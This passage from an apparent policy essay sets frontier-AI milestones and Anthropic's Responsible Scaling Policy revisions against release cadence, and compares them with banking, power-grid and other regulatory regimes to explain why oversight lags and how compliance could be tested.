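The table below lists the main dates for frontier AI, including every version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The last column estimates how many major models one developer would have released since the first date. It assumes one release every 110 days, the figure Gomez and colleagues cite in their work on internal audit.

| Date | Milestone | Days since first row | Estimated releases |
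| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 19, 2023 | Anthropic's policy, version 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| December 18, 2023 | OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework | 90 | 1 |
| May 21, 2024 | Companies promise safety frameworks in Seoul | 245 | 2 |
| August 1, 2024 | The EU's AI Act enters into force | 317 | 3 |
| October 15, 2024 | Anthropic's policy, version 2.0 | 392 | 4 |
| March 31, 2025 | Version 2.1 | 559 | 5 |
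| May 14, 2025 | Version 2.2 | 603 | 5 |
| August 2, 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin | 683 | 6 |
| January 1, 2026 | California's law takes effect | 835 | 8 |
| February 24, 2026 | Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | 889 | 8 |
| April 2, 2026 | Version 3.1 | 926 | 8 |
| April 29, 2026 | Version 3.2 | 953 | 9 |
| May 26, 2026 | Version 3.3 | 980 | 9 |
| July 8, 2026 | Version 3.4 | 1,023 | 9 |
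| August 2, 2026 | The EU's AI Office gains its enforcement powers | 1,048 | 10 |
| January 1, 2027 | New York's law takes effect | 1,200 | 11 |
| August 2, 2027 | EU enforcement reaches older models | 1,413 | 13 |
| January 1, 2028 | Illinois's rules on frameworks and audits begin | 1,565 | 14 |

Anthropic's releases support the estimate. In the 889 days between versions 1.0 and 3.0 of its policy, the company released eight numbered generations of Claude (2.1, 3, 3.5, 3.7, 4, 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6), an average of one every 111 days. The count is low because it leaves out upgrades that kept the same number. Releases may also have sped up since then, because OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to its first partners on June 26, 2026 and Astra 69 days later.

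At one release every 110 days, each developer would have time for about seven releases in the 731 days between the AI Act's entry into force and the date the AI Office could enforce it. Illinois's governor signed its law 544 days before the rules on audits begin, which is time for about five releases. The 810 days between Britain's 2013 act and the start of the Senior Managers Regime would have been time for seven, and the 1,817 days between TSB's failure and Abarca's fine would have been time for 16 or 17.

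An overseer has to follow many developers at once. If ten companies kept to this pace, they would release about 33 major models a year between them.

### Forty years for the American power grid

British banking might be an unusually slow case. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, compared how seven American regimes got companies to protect dangerous sites or sensitive data. The regimes covered industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care.

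Accountability took much longer in the electricity industry than in banking. In 1965 a power failure in Ontario left more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States without electricity. The industry soon responded with voluntary standards, but for decades some companies did not fully follow them. The largest blackout in the grid's history came in 2003. In 2005, 40 years after the Ontario failure, Congress passed a law that let the industry's standards body penalise companies that did not comply.

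The other regimes show that organisations' assessments of their own compliance can be unreliable even once rules exist. Regulators enforcing the US health privacy law at first relied mainly on such assessments. When they began to audit a sample of organisations, they found that many lacked basic safeguards. Defence contractors had also vouched for their own cybersecurity, but audits in 2019 found that some of the contractors sampled did not even use multifactor authentication, such as a code in addition to a password. AI companies' statements about their own compliance deserve caution until somebody independent has checked them.

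A regime can also lapse. The legal authority for the chemical security programme expired in 2023, so the agency in charge can no longer enforce its standards.

RAND's study covers security, such as preventing theft, rather than who approves a release. Mitch and colleagues could not establish which approach produced the best security because too little public data existed on how well the companies protected themselves. So even after decades, it can be easier to tell whether organisations follow a rule than whether the rule makes anyone safer.

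### What causes the delay

Disasters prompt some safety rules but not all. They prompted the rules for the grid and, up to a point, those for British banking, although Parliament acted only after the Libor scandal as well as a financial collapse. But the American rules for chemical plants aimed to prevent a catastrophe before one happened, and AI companies published their frameworks without waiting for one. Disasters may have more effect on how strict rules are than on whether they exist. British regulators can ban a senior manager from the industry, but no law written for frontier AI gives anyone that power over an AI executive.

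Transition periods explain more of the delay. Britain took almost four years to extend its regime from banks to other financial firms, partly because there were so many firms to prepare. That reason is much weaker for frontier AI, because the rules apply to only a few companies. California's law took effect 94 days after the governor signed it, so a long wait is at least partly a choice. Governments can also delay using powers they already have. A 2023 act allowed the British government to extend the regime to stock exchanges and clearing houses, but the government has no plans to do so yet.

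Measuring risk is a more serious problem for AI than it was for banking. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the safety margin mentioned in its policy, because its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence. In February 2026 it wrote that ruling out one threshold for automated research was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. These difficulties are a good reason to be slow in setting numerical limits, but not to delay naming risk owners, because the case against Abarca did not depend on anyone calculating the probability of a failed migration.

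Regulators in both fields have struggled to find enough skilled people. Britain responded partly by reducing their workload. The PRA had pre-approved close to 14,800 people at banks and insurers before the new regime let it concentrate on fewer, more senior posts. American health regulators fared worse, at one point having only 60 investigators to enforce a law that covers more than a million organisations. An AI regulator has far fewer companies to watch, but its staff need rarer skills.

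Organisations probably lose some knowledge when they reorganise, as OpenAI and the British government have done, although it is hard to show how much. In banking, some firms told the PRA that the regime had improved handovers between senior staff. A written list of duties gives a successor somewhere to start, so such lists may help AI companies most when they reorganise often.

Competition was a factor in AI from the start, whereas in banking it mattered mainly after the rules existed, when firms complained that individual accountability put off recruits from abroad and the government wanted faster growth. Mitch and colleagues note that an AI developer may see security as a cost that slows it down, especially if it thinks its rivals are spending less. The same worry led Anthropic to drop its promise to hold back regardless of what its competitors did.

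A common rule can solve this problem, because a careful company no longer loses out to a careless one. Companies sometimes write such rules themselves. After widespread fraud, the payment card industry set security standards for everyone who handles card details, since one careless shop could endanger the rest. AI developers have a similar interest in one another's safety, but a company that expects to win the race has less reason to agree to common rules.

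Long transition periods and staff shortages seem to cause most of the delay that governments could still avoid. Both are easier to fix than the science of measuring risk.

### Weeks to write a rule, years to test it

Writing the text can be quick. Anthropic published four versions of its policy between April 2 and July 8, 2026. Banking regulators published their first changes to lighten the regime on April 22, 2026, and most took effect two days later, according to the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026).

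Governments can also act within days if they use powers they already have, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it made Anthropic withdraw two models. But acting that quickly meant the decision faced less challenge and oversight.

It takes much longer to show that a rule works. The PRA published its first evaluation more than four years after the Senior Managers Regime began, and the first fine over reasonable steps came after seven years. Half of the eight policy versions that Anthropic has replaced lasted 43 days or less. An outside firm that checks compliance once a year could easily find that the company has rewritten the policy several times since its last visit.

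Many of those rewrites were small, and a company shouldn't keep a confusing definition for years just to make it easier to study. But it could keep the most important duties the same while it adjusts the rest. If the person who approves a release, the person who can object and the evidence they must see all stayed the same for two years, an auditor could compare six or seven releases under one arrangement.

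Frequent releases are an advantage here. A bank may replace its main computer system once in a decade, so it gets few chances to learn whether its approval process works. An AI developer goes through its process every few months, and it can also run drills. With the board's permission, an auditor could slip a false result into a test report and see whether anyone noticed before the launch meeting. Such a drill would take days, and it might expose a weakness like the one at TSB, where nobody challenged a confident letter.

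A drill cannot show whether a chief executive would give up a profitable launch if the evidence were unclear and a competitor were about to release a similar model. Anthropic's recent six-week delay is useful evidence, but it is only one decision, which Dario Amodei was free to make himself.
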